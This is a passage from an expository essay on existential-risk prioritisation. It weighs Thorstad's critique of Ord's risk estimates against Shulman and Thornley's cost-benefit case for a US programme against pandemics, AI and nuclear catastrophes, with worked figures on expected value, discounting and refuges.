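The case for putting rare but deadly catastrophes first depends on estimates that nobody can check against experience. In the invented example, if B's chance of killing everyone were 1% instead of 10%, A would overtake B at an r of only 0.1%. Thorstad's doubts about Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics therefore affect the ranking as well as the total. Dividing that estimate by 100 would make it a third of Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

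Thorstad has also argued, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), that high estimates of risk can weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, k. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − k)/k

Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If that were the risk of extinction in every century, humanity could expect only five more centuries' worth of value. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to six. That gain would still be very large, but far smaller than the trillions of lives in the calculation about Parfit's comparison.

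Those trillions depend on the risk becoming very low after a dangerous period. Ord expects this to happen, provided humanity gets through the next few centuries and learns to protect itself. Thorstad thinks the prediction of such a steep and lasting fall needs much stronger support than its defenders have given. If he is right, the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying matters less than Parfit supposed, and the deaths of people now alive should count for more in deciding what to prevent.

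### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war gives a 17% risk over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

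They propose a ten-year American programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, work on AI safety, and measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion. If it reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year:

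$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion

The programme passes the test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

The weakest number is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement about measures nobody has tried on this scale. The programme would break even at about 0.06 points, roughly a thirtieth of the risk Ord's figures imply. But if those figures were ten times too high, it would have to remove a third of the risk to break even. The pandemic measures have a firmer basis. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect those measures to cost.

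A government that followed this approach would give higher priority to preventing nuclear war than one that cared above all about the distant future, because such a war could kill billions of people now even if humanity almost always recovered. But both governments would start with many of the same measures against pandemics and dangerous AI. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect the ordinary approach to achieve most of the possible reduction in existential risk. They add that voters would reject the very high taxes and cuts to public services that the alternative could require.

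Spending beyond that point would also achieve less, because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Suppose safer laboratories and better outbreak detection would each halve a 1% risk. The first one adopted would remove half a percentage point, and the second would remove only a quarter of a point.

Refuges are the main exception to this agreement. They could save only a small share of the people now alive, so they are hard to justify when a government counts only those people's lives. Shulman and Thornley would justify them instead by citizens' willingness to pay for the sake of future generations, much as people pay to protect wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.
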